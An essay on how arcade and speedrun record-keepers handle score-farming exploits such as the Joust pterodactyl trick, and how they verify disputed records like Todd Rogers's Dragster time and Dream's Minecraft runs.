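Williams corrected the program and released a new ROM, as Atari had done with Asteroids. The *Joust* entry in MobyGames, an online database of games, describes a second fault, on the right of the screen, where one platform slightly overhangs another. A bird that skims the lower platform on its belly can squeeze through where the two meet, then drop out underneath and surprise an enemy. The game's creator, John Newcomer, said in interviews that players liked this so much that the team left it in. It seems sensible to have kept the belly flop, which gave players another way to fight, and removed the pterodactyl trick, which gave them a reason to stop.

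Repairing the game means referees don't have to judge anyone's play, as long as they know which version the player used. Joust's programmer, Bill Pfutzenreuter, used the default score at the top of the high-score table to mark the version, so that people could identify the chips without opening the cabinet. *Joust 100 million point gauntlet* (1500points, 2013) quotes him as saying that 107,212 meant version 1.07 and 109,102 meant version 1.09. But he thinks he forgot to change the number for the pterodactyl fix because the team was in a hurry, so the score may not show whether a machine has the fix.

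According to the listing that players usually repeat, red-label chips show 107,212 and have the bug. Yellow-label chips also have the bug but show 109,102, the same number as the corrected green-label chips. A referee who sees 109,102 therefore can't tell whether the machine has the fix. The colors can mislead too, since old MAME release notes include a "green" version among those with the bug and list the corrected one as "white/green".

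Players can also undo a repair. A 1990s collection for home computers included the corrected version of Joust, and MobyGames' *Williams Arcade Classics* mentions a patch that restores the bug.

Missile Command players didn't need a patch, because most of them stayed with the older revision 2. In this Atari game, the player defends six cities from falling missiles and can earn a bonus city every 10,000 points. *Missile Command Revision 2 vs. 3* (McFadden, 2021) explains the error that occurs at 810,000 points. To count the cities a player has earned, the program repeatedly subtracts 10,000 from the score until the result is negative. The first subtraction leaves 800,000, which the processor treats as a negative number, so the count stops at zero. The program then subtracts the 80 cities it has already awarded. Its counter holds only values from 0 to 255, so zero minus 80 becomes 176, and the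 player receives 176 cities at once. If the player has lost exactly six cities by then, the 80 they have left plus 176 makes 256, which the counter stores as zero, and the game ends.

Revision 3 corrects this, along with a fault at waves 255 and 256 that multiplies some points by 256 instead of 6. Players haven't adopted the revision, partly because it is less common and probably also because they would have to beat the old scores without the 176 cities. Repairing a game after people have set records in it effectively creates a new game, and players may prefer the old one.

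Modern re-releases have the same problem, but they at least reach new players. In the discussion of milking that Licorice began, Steven said the Japanese studio M2 had removed infinite milking from the normal modes of Thunder Force IV and Kyuukyoku Tiger, although it carelessly missed one place where it was possible in Thunder Force IV. M2 also tried to fix the scoring of ESP Ra.De. in a version called Psi, but Steven thought the result was only slightly less broken. Licorice wondered why players didn't make such fixes themselves. Steven expected that almost nobody would play them without an official release, and that scores from a changed game would mostly not be comparable with scores from the original.

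A maker can also improve a game for record-keepers without removing an exploit. Larry DeMar, one of the designers of Robotron: 2084, prepared a new program for competitive players more than thirty years after the game came out. According to Arcade Heroes' *Robotron2084 getting official update 2015 tie die romset* (2014), the screen shows the number of lives and the ten-millions digit of the score, and the owner can require from 10,000 to 75,000 points for an extra life. Raising that threshold makes every kind of farming less rewarding, and a referee only has to check one setting.

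### Banning the technique or capping it

Most record-keepers can't change the game, so they write a rule. After the Joust artist Python Anghelo died in 2014, Twin Galaxies created a Joust scoring challenge in his honor. Players may use either the early red version of the game or the corrected green one, but on the red version they may not go "Tery hunting", which the rules define as stopping the progress of the wave to kill only pterodactyls.

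This definition depends partly on intent, like the general leeching rule, but it also describes what a referee would see: the lava troll holds one gray enemy while the player sits on a ledge killing one pterodactyl after another. Hardly anyone could do this for long by accident. The ban was in place when the track opened, so it didn't affect any older records, which is why it is easiest to ban a strategy on a new leaderboard.

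The same track has a stricter rule for wave 8 and every fifth wave after it, when pterodactyls come out at the start. Players may not stand on a platform and kill them immediately, but may kill them later in the wave, once they are flying around. This bans an efficient opening that doesn't delay the wave, so the rule has little to do with farming, but it is reasonable on a track meant to give experts a new challenge.

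A rule is easier to enforce when it requires a visible action. On a two-player Mario Bros. track, Twin Galaxies forbids players from standing on the POW, a block that they can hit only three times. Players must use it up with three consecutive hits at the start of each stage, and again after every bonus stage. Leaving the block in place breaks the rule, so a referee doesn't need to ask why somebody left it there.

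A cap can allow some use of a technique without letting it dominate the score. On a two-player track for the sequel, Joust 2, Twin Galaxies disqualifies a score if the players kill more than ten pterodactyls in a wave, an offense it calls point-scrabbing. Referees can enforce this rule just by counting. But a per-wave cap doesn't limit the total score if the waves never end. In the original Joust, ten pterodactyls would still earn 10,000 points a wave, half the points needed for an extra life. Caps work better in games that end, such as P.O.W., with its three visits to a doorway.

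On the same Joust 2 track, Twin Galaxies noticed that one player on a team could die quickly and leave the other to play on to a very large score. In May 2011, it decided that the game ends once one player is out of lives, except that the partner may finish the current wave. It left existing scores on the board. This was fair to people who had broken no rule, but a new team may now have to beat a total that it can't legally reach in the same way. A separate track for the new rule would have avoided this, but would have left the old track with no new players.

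If a keeper changes a track, it should at least keep the old rules visible. When Twin Galaxies corrected the difficulty setting for another game from 3 to 2 in April 2019, it left the wrong settings below the new ones, so readers can still see what earlier players may have followed.

Shooting-game players often use informal bans. Meriscan said that their forum forbids certain infinite milks in Strikers 1945 and Daioh for score entries. Rastan78, in the same discussion, suggested counting only scores from games that the player finishes. Players could still milk, but one who used up every life at an early checkpoint couldn't finish the game. The rule suits games that have an ending, and a referee can check it quickly. Rastan78 would apply it only to the highest places, so that beginners could still post their progress.

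### Limiting lives

Twin Galaxies separates marathon settings, which let players earn unlimited extra lives, from tournament settings, which usually restrict lives or raise the difficulty. In pbj's forum contest, *All New BYOAC High Score Competition! Game #49 (278)* (2019), a player called yamatetsu gave the Twin Galaxies settings for Joust as five lives, difficulty 5 and no extra lives. MARP uses the same settings. The machine's default settings differ only in giving an extra life every 20,000 points.

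This one setting makes a large difference to scores. Older listings, including the database Arcade History, give James Vollandt's marathon record as 107,216,700, about 107 times Don Morlan's tournament record of 1,002,500. ExoticA's *Lost In Translation/Joust* takes the same figures from an October 2008 edition of an arcade database, so both may be out of date. The effect was smaller for negative1, an ordinary player in pbj's contest, who had 65,200 points after five lives and finished the same game with 505,500 because of the extra lives.

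Vollandt's 1985 Joust record stood for 25 years. In October 2010, John McAllister, who held the Asteroids record, scored 107,301,150 on Joust in about 53 hours, according to forum members who followed the live video in mr.Curmudgeon (2010), *Live Web Broadcast of JOUST world record attempt*. He had saved up so many lives that he could leave the machine for ten minutes at a time, and he still had about 105 when he stopped. Kotaku's *New World Record In Joust Awaiting Certification* reports that he dumped them in the lava to end the game. He beat Vollandt by 84,450 points, or about two and a half minutes of play at his average pace. He could have kept playing, so his score mostly reflects when he decided to stop.

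Someone called redelf submitted the top score on Twin Galaxies' *Points [Marathon/Single Player]*, the Joust marathon board, in January 2018. Vollandt's score is 99.92 percent of redelf's, so redelf's must be about 107.3 million. That fits McAllister's total, and the entry may be the same game submitted later.

The pterodactyl trick doesn't seem to explain these marathon scores. Guinness World Records' *Longest videogame marathon playing a 2D platform game* gives Vollandt's time as 67 hours and 30 minutes, or 1.6 million points an hour. McAllister averaged 2 million. A player hunting pterodactyls at full speed would earn more than three times as much, so either player is unlikely to have done it for most of the game. negative1 said that the five-life limit exists because a good player could play all day even without the trick. Williams's repair removed the fastest way to farm, but experts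 could still play more or less forever.

A limit on lives doesn't replace the repair, either. Suppose a hunter on the early version makes one fatal mistake every 200 kills. Five lives would then last about 1,000 kills and earn a million points, roughly Morlan's record. At two kills a second, this takes a little over eight minutes, plus the time to trap an enemy again after each death. The limit works well if players run a reasonably high risk of dying for each point they earn. Otherwise, a tournament track also needs the corrected program or a ban on hunting.

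"Tournament settings" can differ from game to game. In the maze game Pengo, Twin Galaxies gives players five lives and a bonus life at 30,000 points. The Mario Bros. team track has three lives and an extra one at 20,000. For the shooting game Galaga, Kotaku Australia describes a tournament track with five lives and no bonuses, as in Joust. Anyone comparing records has to look up the settings.

Kotaku Australia reports that Armando Gonzalez broke a 1989 Galaga marathon record with 17,684,050 points in 10 hours and 50 minutes. He had broken the tournament record earlier in the same year as his marathon run. So the two tracks can reward some of the same skill, even though the marathon also requires a player to stay at the machine for many hours.

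The physical cost of marathons is a good argument for limiting lives. Lon McDonald made three attempts on the Joust record. In May 2013, his back gave out around the 32-hour mark. In his next attempt, in June, he had a ruptured disc in his neck, and his wife was putting ice on it from 70 million points onwards. By 75 million, he was losing feeling in his fingertips and couldn't tell how hard he was pressing the flap button. "The machine was playing fine", he wrote afterwards in a message that 1500points passed on. John Salter played Armor Attack for 85 hours and 16 minutes. Kotaku's *The New Longest Arcade Game Run In History* explains that he napped while the game used up some of his spare lives.

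Twin Galaxies has tried to regulate marathons directly. Its 1983 rules, which Perfect Pac-Man's *Dot nine supplemental* quotes, allowed ten minutes of rest for every two hours of play and banned holding patterns, in which a player stays safe without doing anything. The rules also required players to be "actively scoring points at all times", but that requirement would not have ruled out pterodactyl hunting, in which a player scores twice a second.

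### Splitting the track or labelling the score

If players disagree about whether to allow a technique, a record-keeper can create separate categories for runs with and without it. Old scores can stay, and neither side has to prove the other wrong. Speedrunners do this routinely, often adding a "glitchless" category beside a main one that allows glitches, so that people who prefer the game as it was designed can race each other. The puzzle game Portal has separate rankings for runs that leave the level's boundaries, runs that stay inside them, and runs without glitches.

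Somebody still has to decide what counts as a glitch on a glitchless track, so people argue about which category a technique belongs in rather than whether to allow it. But the stakes are lower, because a player who loses the argument can submit the run in another category. Meriscan suggested the same arrangement for R-Type, with a second category in which players may milk a checkpoint once or not at all.

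Splitting a board also leaves fewer players on each one. Twin Galaxies' Joust marathon board has only 17 entries, nine of them from 1983. Two boards with eight or nine names each wouldn't offer much competition. Shmups Wiki's list of Japanese shooting-game records, *STG Hall of Records/P*, divides the game Pink Sweets into twelve rankings by mode, by ship and by whether the player used a bug that gives infinite lives. A few names appear in several of them.

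The Pink Sweets split also shows how much the bug helps. With the ship Lace, the best score is 28,568,000 with the bug and 26,890,170 without it. With Kasumi, the best score without the bug, 20,596,520, is more than three million higher than the best with it. The comparison isn't clean, because the players used different hardware and the bug-free scores are more recent, but infinite lives help less here than one might expect. In 2006, before the categories were well established, a player asked in Japanese whether the infinite-lives bug was acceptable for the rankings, using the question as the name on a score submitted to the magazine Arcadia.

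Keepers don't always split a game's rankings when they could. One shooting game listed on Shmups Wiki's *STG Hall of Records/0-9* has two versions, and only one lets players score by bumping into walls in the fourth stage. The Japanese keepers rank both versions together. This is simpler, but players whose machine runs the other version start at a disadvantage.

A lighter remedy is to label the score. Many Japanese records carry the remark "autofire", which means that a device fires repeatedly while the player holds the button. Some entries for P-47 Aces also list a macro button and a button for moving frame by frame. For Parodius Da!, the wiki lists scores with autofire separately from scores without it, which is a stronger measure than a remark. The best scores with the Octopus character are 3,308,600 with autofire and 3,061,000 without, a difference of about eight percent. In a combined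 ranking, that gap could easily change the order of the leading players, and a remark would only explain the change.

A label works much less well when farmed scores far exceed ordinary ones. On Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard*, a ranking for Atari's home console, Glen Sampson has 2,043,600 points on Infiltrate, with a note that he sat in the lower left corner and kept firing. Below him is Garrett Holland with 100,250 and a note that he didn't do this. The notes usefully disclose the difference, but in a single ranking Holland would need more than twenty times his score to overtake Sampson. By listing both, the Compendium has more or less created two tracks without saying so.

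Licorice wanted to adjust scores instead. Each life left at the end would be worth slightly more than a player could earn by using it to milk points. If the best R-Type checkpoint gave 112,889 points, for example, a spare life might count for 120,000. A player who finished with a million points and ten lives would have 2,200,000, and would beat somebody with two million points and no lives left. For boss milking, Licorice proposed a time penalty. If players lost 300 points for each second over a par time of 40 minutes, a two-hour game that scored two million points would drop to 560,000.

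This is ingenious because it removes the incentive without requiring a referee to recognize a deliberate death, but nobody else in the discussion much wanted it. pja thought having to get out a calculator afterwards would spoil a good score. Meriscan pointed out that the time penalty would require a video of every game. The most serious objection came from Rastan78, who said players would plan around the formula. They might kill some bosses quickly to save time for milking others, and a cautious player with a weak weapon would lose points without having farmed anything. Licorice replied that such trade-offs would be more interesting than sitting in a safe spot for twenty minutes. Licorice may well be right, but is conceding that the formula makes a different game.

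### Permitting it

The Atari Compendium scoreboard is the clearest example of a permissive record-keeper. Its rules, as updated in October 2025, allow point-pressing, autofire and pausing. The site's stated aim is to record high scores rather than physical endurance. Unlike a limit on lives, pausing addresses the worst feature of marathons, the need to go without sleep, while still letting players farm for as long as they like.

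This saves a great deal of refereeing, because nobody has to decide whether a player was trying to make progress or how many visits to a doorway are too many. Older farmed scores can also stay. But in the games where farming works, the ranking is no longer a good measure of skill, and the notes on Infiltrate and a few other games are partly meant to make up for that.

Even the Compendium bars players from exploiting glitches or scoring anomalies, and it keeps a list of known ones. Its Congo Bongo record, for example, doesn't count the extra lives that come from a rollover glitch. The site also doesn't track games that are easy to max out. The line between point-pressing and a glitch would be hard to draw in the arcade version of Joust. A player who stands on a ledge and kills whatever flies at them seems to be point-pressing, but Williams considered it a bug and fixed it. A permissive record-keeper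 still has to decide what kind of exploit it is dealing with, though less often than a strict one.

### Closing the scoreboard

The most drastic remedy is to close a game's ranking, as Japanese keepers do over an infinite pattern. NMK's Rapid Hero never had an official ranking because, according to Shmups Wiki, Gamest reported an infinite pattern in its issue of 15 August 1994, right after the game's release. The final boss doesn't time out, so a player can keep scoring points from it forever. The same happened to Area 88 because turrets at its final boss keep reappearing, although Shmups Wiki lists a score of its own for that game.

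If the record-keepers find the pattern later, the last score usually stays, as it did for A-Jax. Shmups Wiki's *STG Hall of Records/Database/en* gives that score as 2,343,600 and notes that the player died on purpose five times. A purist might also object to the deliberate deaths, but they are limited in number.

Closure needs hardly any enforcement, and it can't be unfair to a particular player because nobody can submit a score any more. But it shuts out everyone who would happily have played without the infinite pattern. The forum players who ban a milk in Strikers 1945 still have a contest, while the official keepers never gave Rapid Hero players one. Gamest, a magazine that collected scores from arcades all over Japan, might have found a ban hard to enforce, which would make closure more reasonable for it than for a website with videos.

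Record-keepers have to be sure that a scoring pattern is infinite before they close a game's ranking. According to Shmups Wiki, the last boss in Gemini Wing keeps producing small enemies worth 30 points each but leaves after about 30 minutes, so the ranking is still open. If the players testing this had stopped after twenty minutes, the pattern would have looked infinite, and the game might have lost its ranking unnecessarily.

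The keepers set 10,000,000-point targets for a different reason, to spare players' time. Three players passed the target in P-47: The Freedom Fighter in August 1988, and the ranking closed with all three tied for first. A poster in *The STG Hall of Records [CLOSED]*, an older forum thread, explained that such targets mean nobody has to play the shooting game Raiden for a hundred hours to reach the counter's real limit. In 2017 a player called Y.Y.Y reached that limit in P-47, scoring 99,999,999 after 34 hours. At that pace, the original target takes about three and a half hours.

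A target can come within reach suddenly. In February 1989, the record for Heavy Unit was 1,865,600. Shmups Wiki shows three players above 10,000,000 a month later, and the keepers closed the ranking. The jump suggests that players had discovered how to keep a game going, after which there was little left to compare.

Battle Garegga is often mentioned as another closed game, but the evidence is weaker. In the forum thread *Awesome Battle Garegga Stage 5 Milking*, trap15 recalled, explicitly from memory, that official tracking had ended because of a boss called Black Heart. With exactly the right timing, the boss can still take damage but never times out, so a player can milk it indefinitely. trap15 added that the game gets harder as the milking continues, so a player who overdoes it may not survive the rest. Players still compete for high scores, and Shmups Wiki's *Battle Garegga/Video Index*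 lists scores of up to 17,009,720.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

Record-keepers can combine these remedies, and probably should for Joust. The corrected program stops the hunting, and a five-life limit stops the two-day games. A marathon track preserves the scores of players who enjoyed those long games. The table shows when each remedy makes most sense.

| Condition | Remedy | Main cost | What a referee checks | Older records |
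|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker is willing to help, and few records exist yet | Repair the game | Programming, new chips or a new release | The game version | Still valid, but only for the old version |
| The technique is easy to recognize and has little other use | Ban it | Writing a clear definition | A recording of the play | Safest on a new track; otherwise keep old scores and date the rule |
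| A little of the technique is normal play, and the game ends | Cap it | Agreeing on a number | A count | May be out of reach for players under the cap |
| Experts can play for days even without the exploit | Limit lives | A new track, and a ban as well if farming is nearly safe | The machine's settings | Stay on the marathon track |
| Two groups want different contests, and both are big enough | Split the track | Fewer players on each board | Which category a run belongs in | Move to the track that fits, if the method is known |
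| The technique changes scores only slightly, or there are too few players to split | Label the score | Almost none | Which technique or device the player used | Stay, with a note if the method is known |
| The farming runs out, or players don't mind it | Permit it | Scores show less about skill | Only glitches and fraud | Stay |
| Anyone competent can score forever, and a ban is impractical | Close the scoreboard | The end of the official contest | Whether the pattern really is infinite | The last record or a shared target stays at the top |

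## Checking that a claimed score was really played

A referee can't enforce a limit on doorways or a ban on pterodactyl hunting without knowing what the player did, and often starts with only a score and the player's word. Referees usually establish the machine and its settings, collect evidence of the game, watch it or play it back, and then check whether the program could have produced the result. For years, record-keepers skipped that last step on some of their best-known records.

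### Fixing the machine

The referee needs the ROM version and the DIP switch settings, and for a home console, the television standard as well. European consoles run at 50 frames a second and American ones at 60. In the forum thread *Barnstorming game* (Arensmeyer, 2002), Thomas Jentzsch pointed out that Activision usually didn't adjust the European versions of its Atari games for the slower rate. Twenty minutes on the clock in Pitfall last 24 real minutes in Europe, so the player has a fifth longer to react to everything.

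Games played on emulators need additional rules. *Referee notes for ZX Spectrum Submissions*, by a former Twin Galaxies referee for that British home computer, bans clones of the machine. It also requires a recording to start at the computer's copyright screen, before the game loads, which leaves the player almost no chance to type in changes to the program. Many arcade machines store high scores and settings in memory that persists without power. Twin Galaxies' *MAME* page tells players to disable this memory in the emulator for most of these machines, because otherwise a recording may not play back correctly.

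Genuine equipment can also run a game incorrectly. Rogers, the player behind the Barnstorming record, once made a videotape of Atari games with corrupted graphics and extra digits in the score. Stilphen, in *Questions Abound Regarding Todd Rogers' Dragster Record*, prints pictures from the tape and blames a flawed graphics chip, a weak power supply or somebody fiddling with the power switch. Even if a referee confirms that the console and cartridge are authentic, the game on screen may still be altered.

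### From photographs to video

In the early 1980s, Activision gave a cloth patch to anyone who mailed in a photograph of a television showing a good enough score. A photograph is evidence that a screen once displayed a number, but it doesn't show who played, on what settings or by what method. Stilphen also notes that cameras of the time photographed television screens so poorly that a 6 could pass for a 5.

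A live referee sees far more, including the player, the machine and the whole game. But afterwards, only the referee's account remains, and memories change. Fifteen years after the dispute over Barnstorming, a former Twin Galaxies volunteer commented on element14, a site for engineers, that a flight with every obstacle removed had been half a second slower than the disputed record. In tests that players posted at the time, the difference was about 0.03 seconds, so the volunteer, who had been right in the dispute, remembered it as more than ten times larger than it was.

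Other people can check a videotape, frame by frame if necessary, provided they can get hold of it. Twin Galaxies used to keep tapes confidential because top players wanted to protect their strategies. Everyone else had to trust the few referees who had watched a tape, so to them a taped record was not much better than a witnessed one. A tape of the screen also doesn't prove what was pressing the buttons or which machine produced the picture. The second point later became an issue in the dispute over Billy Mitchell's Donkey Kong scores.

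An autofire device can add many points in games that reward fast shooting. Tim Morrow, a newcomer to MARP, calculated its value in the shooting game Star Force. It made 50,000-point bonuses easy to collect in at least four places and 80,000-point bonuses in at least three, for 440,000 points in all. He estimated that it also gave the player about two extra lives. A good player firing by hand scored between 1 million and 1.5 million points. Video of the player's hands and controls can reveal an autofire device or a second person helping, but it can't show whether somebody has changed the program.

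### Input replays and slow motion

MAME runs the arcade machine's original program. If the program, settings, starting memory and player's inputs are the same, the game plays out identically every time. An INP file therefore needs to store only the inputs. When a referee plays it back, MAME rebuilds the whole game from them, including the enemies and points.

An INP file is harder to fake than a photograph or a tape because it contains no score to edit. A cheat would have to find inputs that really earn the points. Anyone can download the recording to check the score and learn how the player earned it. If the file doesn't play back properly, the referee has no reason to accept it.

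The weakness is that a game can be real and still not have been played at normal speed. In *Slow Motion Recording & Pausing*, an early MARP discussion, Tim Morrow described using a utility for slowing down old computer games to record a few minutes of Star Force. The game ran at an average of 25 frames a second instead of 60, so he had 24 seconds to react to ten seconds of play. When he played the file back without the utility, it ran at the full 60 and showed his ship weaving through enemy bullets. He also paused a recording several times and found no trace of the pauses in the playback.

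Ben Jos Walbeehm complained that Morrow had just taught people how to cheat, and Morrow replied that the cheats already knew. Brian McLean wanted to keep pausing because he had an elderly dog that couldn't always wait for the end of a long game. The file wouldn't show a pause, whether the player took it to let out a dog or to study the screen.

A member called Chad suggested adding the start and end times to each file in encrypted form. A referee could then calculate the average speed:

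frames per second = frames in the file / seconds between start and end

A ten-minute game at normal speed has 36,000 frames. If recording it took 24 minutes, the player ran it at 25 frames a second. But Chad saw that a skilled cheat could defeat his idea by finding the encryption method in MAME's public source code and using it to add false times. Walbeehm thought the idea would still stop most people, since only programmers could get around it. He proposed that MARP require a special build of MAME and put the verification data at the end of each file, so that ordinary versions could still play the recording.

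Even when the clocks are accurate, the average frame rate is a weak test. If the player in the ten-minute game slows only the hardest 20 seconds to half speed, the game takes 20 seconds longer and still averages 58 frames a second. It is better to prevent such tricks, which is why WolfMAME blocks pausing. The emulators that Twin Galaxies accepted for the ZX Spectrum go further, with a competition mode that ends the recording if the game runs too slowly or the user does anything except play.

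The Spectrum files also carry a digital signature, a code that a checking program uses to confirm which emulator made the file and that nobody has altered it since. The emulator adds a "week code" too. Organizers of a regular Spectrum competition released a new one each week so that players couldn't save up good games and submit them at the last minute. Twin Galaxies accepted any week code, but required one as proof that the player had used competition mode. It banned one emulator that lets players rewind a recording and try again.

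Twin Galaxies later proposed letting players submit MAME games without WolfMAME, and the published rules now allow it. Players who do this must supply the INP file and a video of the complete performance, including the launch of the game, with hands and controls visible throughout. The two kinds of evidence complement each other fairly well, because the INP file shows what the program did with the inputs and the video shows a person making them at normal speed.

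None of this stops somebody with enough skill from building a dishonest emulator. In the MARP discussion, Mark Longridge suggested asking the player behind any suspicious recording to repeat the performance on a real arcade machine and send a tape. If the player refused, the score would be removed. Longridge thought such elaborate cheating had probably never happened.

### What the program can produce

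Longridge also gave a good reason not to reject a score just because it looks too high. In 1985 he thought that no human could score 901,000 on Ms. Pac-Man and that no one would pass 5 million on Galaga. He later watched one player score 901,000 and another 7 million. Other players' scores are only a hint of what is possible, so it is better to compare a claimed score with the rules built into the game.

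A referee who knows the game can sometimes easily tell that something is wrong with a score, even without a recording. In Wabbit, a game for Atari's home console, points come in multiples of five and the game ends at 1,300, but Twin Galaxies listed Todd Rogers with 1,698. Around the same time, Rogers had a much more famous record in Barnstorming, a game whose limit took more work to find.

Activision hired Rogers in the early 1980s to tour the United States promoting its games. In Barnstorming, the player flies a plane through ten barns as quickly as possible, dodging windmills and birds. Every climb or dive slows the plane. The company's spring 1983 newsletter credited Rogers with 32.74 seconds, which would still be an excellent time. According to *I have reason to believe Todd Rogers was dishonest*, a letter from Activision in February 1986 repeated that time, but another in July gave 32.04.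 Twin Galaxies took its record from the second letter.

In July 2002, Jeffy Arensmeyer asked on a forum how anyone could fly that fast. He and Jentzsch each edited the windmills out of the program and flew in a straight line, and both finished in 32.07 seconds. Jentzsch once got 32.05, which left the test only a narrow margin. But in the unedited game, a player has to dive into the barns and climb over the windmills, which adds more than half a second. The best tool-assisted run with the obstacles in place, published in 2017, took 32.69 seconds.

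Several people at Twin Galaxies vouched for Rogers, and one member said he had seen the secret strategy. Then a referee, Wolff Morrow (not the Morrow of the MARP experiment), wrote that he had reached the same conclusion months earlier by studying the game frame by frame. He had raised it privately and got into trouble for it. Ron Corcoran, the chief editor, traced the letters and decided that a typing error had probably turned the 7 into a 0. A week after Arensmeyer's question, the head referee, Robert Mruczek, withdrew the 32.04 and recognized a time of 32.77 that Twin Galaxies had on tape.

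Corcoran said three referees had also seen Rogers finish in 32.50 the year before. He first proposed making that the record, then decided it couldn't stand without a tape. He was wise to change his mind, since 32.50 is faster than the later tool-assisted run. He later reported that Rogers had repeated the time on tape at an exhibition in August 2002, but nobody ever published the tape.

*New developments on Barnstorming on Atari 2600* (2018) explains how the plane can beat 32.04 seconds after all. The program starts a counter at ten and subtracts one each time the plane enters a barn. If the plane only just enters and then hits the roof at the right spot, the barn counts, but the collision throws the plane backwards. The player can then enter the same barn again and lower the counter again. The player ersatz_cats, who wrote the article, used this trick on an original console to finish in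 29.97 seconds. A tool-assisted run took about 15 seconds.

So the 2002 tests had proved less than people thought. They showed that nobody could fly past ten barns in 32.04 seconds, but the program doesn't require ten barns. Wolff Morrow had qualified the claim with "on a glitch-free run", but Mruczek had wrongly assured everyone that no glitch could produce a faster time.

ersatz_cats argues that the discovery doesn't rescue Rogers's record, because the 32.04 first appeared in 1986 as a changed copy of an older 32.74. This evidence from the letters is stronger than the speed test, since it doesn't depend on having found every glitch. The witnessed 32.50 is another matter. Somebody using the trick could easily have achieved it, though a referee who knew the course should have noticed the game ending with windmills still to come.

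In 2002 Rogers blamed third parties for handling scores carelessly, and he later suggested that he might have played a prototype cartridge at a trade show. He told Kotaku Australia that he had known about the roof trick from the beginning, considered it cheesy and never used it. He said Activision's staff had watched his whole performance.

### The 5.51-second Dragster race

Rogers's best-known record was in Dragster, a 1980 Activision racing game in which a good race lasts under six seconds. The player uses a clutch to shift up through the gears, and the engine blows up if it revs too high. Rogers's time of 5.51 seconds dates from 1982. Twin Galaxies added it around 2000, relying on Activision. Guinness World Records, relying on Twin Galaxies, later recognized it as the longest-standing video game record. Rogers says he sent Activision a photograph in 1982, but the photograph is no longer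 available.

The game's clock moves in steps of about a thirtieth of a second, so the possible times in this range are 5.61, 5.57, 5.54 and 5.51. In 2017, the speedrunner Eric Koziel, who plays as Omnigamer, worked out how the program calculates speed. He published a spreadsheet that lets anyone test a pattern of gear changes (Omnigamer, 2017). His best result was 5.57, two steps slower than Rogers's 5.51.

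Another player suspected that the real game might allow something that Koziel's spreadsheet model left out. In a submission to TASVideos, this player described taking the program apart independently, which was manageable because it has only about 800 instructions. The program repeats one main loop every frame, and the game's clock counts those repetitions. Timing errors in an emulator therefore can't change the result, as long as the emulator carries out the instructions in the right order.

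The second analysis found that Koziel had wrongly assumed that the tachometer, which measures engine speed, always started at a multiple of three. The game doesn't reset it between races, so a race can start with any value from 0 to 31. The race also depends on an internal frame counter, which can start at any of 16 values, so there are 512 possible starts. The player wrote a program to search for the fastest race from each one, and none was better than 5.57.

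Dick Moreland had already filed a formal dispute with Twin Galaxies in August 2017. Twin Galaxies asked Ben Heck, who hosts an electronics show, to test the claim on a real console. Heck built a replacement for the console's memory so he could follow the game's data and time the inputs to the frame. Stilphen reports that even when the equipment changed gear exactly as Rogers wanted, it did not come close to 5.51, and that the tests agreed with Koziel's analysis.

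Rogers stood by his time. He told Kotaku, in *Doubt And Drama Still Haunt An Old, Seemingly Impossible Atari World Record*, that he had repeated it at shows in Chicago and Detroit in 1982. He said there were about nine ways to shift gears and that Koziel was testing only one of them, without allowing for "the human element". In 2002 he had said he revved the engine during the countdown so that he was already in second gear when the race began. Stilphen notes that people who examined the program found it doesn't allow this.

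The game's designer, David Crane, supported him. Crane said that Activision had checked the time by the accepted methods of the day, and that a Polaroid would have been very hard to fake. He also found the number convincing because Activision's own tests had given a theoretical best of 5.54, and somebody inventing a record would have been unlikely to guess 5.51, which is exactly one step faster. But Stilphen points out that every Dragster time ends in 1, 4 or 7, as regular players soon notice, so picking a plausible time wasn't difficult. And a photograph of 5.61, which the game can produce, might have looked like 5.51.

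Activision's figure of 5.54 is a more serious objection, because it too is faster than the analysis allows. But nobody has produced the test behind it, and Stilphen writes that Crane couldn't verify the result. The 1983 newsletter listed two other players with times of 5.51, but nobody has been able to find them. Rogers said Activision had disqualified them because, unlike him, they couldn't explain how they did it.

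Crane reasonably asked why the mathematical analysis disagreed with the empirical evidence, but by 2017 hardly any of that evidence was left, and there was no photograph or tape to examine. Stevivor's *Longest standing gaming record invalidated* quotes Twin Galaxies as saying that it could find no one willing to state on the record that they had seen what Activision saw.

In January 2018, Twin Galaxies removed all of Rogers's scores and banned him from its leaderboards. Its staff concluded that times below 5.57 seconds were impossible "under standard and normal play conditions", according to Kotaku's *Infamous Atari Player Disqualified From World Record After 35 Years*. Thirteen speedrunners had reached 5.57 by then, but none had beaten it. Guinness also removed his records.

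The wording doesn't rule out a faulty console. Koziel had said that a stuck value in memory might conceivably produce 5.51. The record still wouldn't have been valid, since a race with a head start caused by a fault can't be fairly compared with anyone else's. The Dragster analysis is much stronger than the Barnstorming test, because Arensmeyer and Jentzsch tried only one way of flying, while the Dragster search covered every start its author could identify and used a model that agreed with Koziel's.

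Still, the software analysis concerned only one record, and Twin Galaxies deleted all of Rogers's. Digital Trends reports that it also relied on circumstantial evidence about his other scores. He had 65,000,000 points on a version of Centipede, where the runner-up had 58,078. GamesMEA's *Holder of World's Longest-Standing Videogame Record Disqualified* reports that Mruczek had once asked Rogers for proof of six to eight scores, and Rogers replied that the tapes were buried among hundreds of others. Rogers has said that Twin Galaxies later lost some of his tapes. Some of the deleted scores were probably genuine, but the organization had no good way to tell which.

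### Dream's luck

A result can also be possible under a program's rules but extremely unlikely. In October 2020, the Minecraft player Dream livestreamed a series of speedruns in which he kept getting the random items he needed. There was ample video evidence, and no single moment in it looked wrong.

To finish Minecraft, players need ender pearls and blaze rods. The fastest way to get pearls is to trade gold with creatures called piglins, who hand over a random item. Each trade has a 20 in 423 chance (about 4.7 percent) of yielding pearls. Enemies called blazes drop a rod half the time. The volunteer moderators of the game's leaderboard counted pearl trades and rod drops over six consecutive streams, and published their analysis as *Dream Investigation Results Official Report by the Minecraft Speedrunning Team* (2020).

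| | Attempts | Expected successes | Dream's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades yielding pearls | 262 | 12.4 | 42 |
| Blazes dropping rods | 305 | 152.5 | 211 |

The chance of at least *k* successes in *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p*, is the sum of C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for every *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* attempts succeed. This comes to 5.65 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 177 billion, for the pearls and roughly 1 in 110 billion for the rods.

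These figures exaggerate the case against Dream, because people examined his streams for the very reason that he seemed lucky. If thousands of people play the lottery, it's no surprise that somebody wins. In their report, which a forum member copied into *Don't Break The Chain*, the moderators imagine an investigator called Shifty Sam who wants to frame Dream and picks whatever data looks worst. They then correct for the advantages Sam would have.

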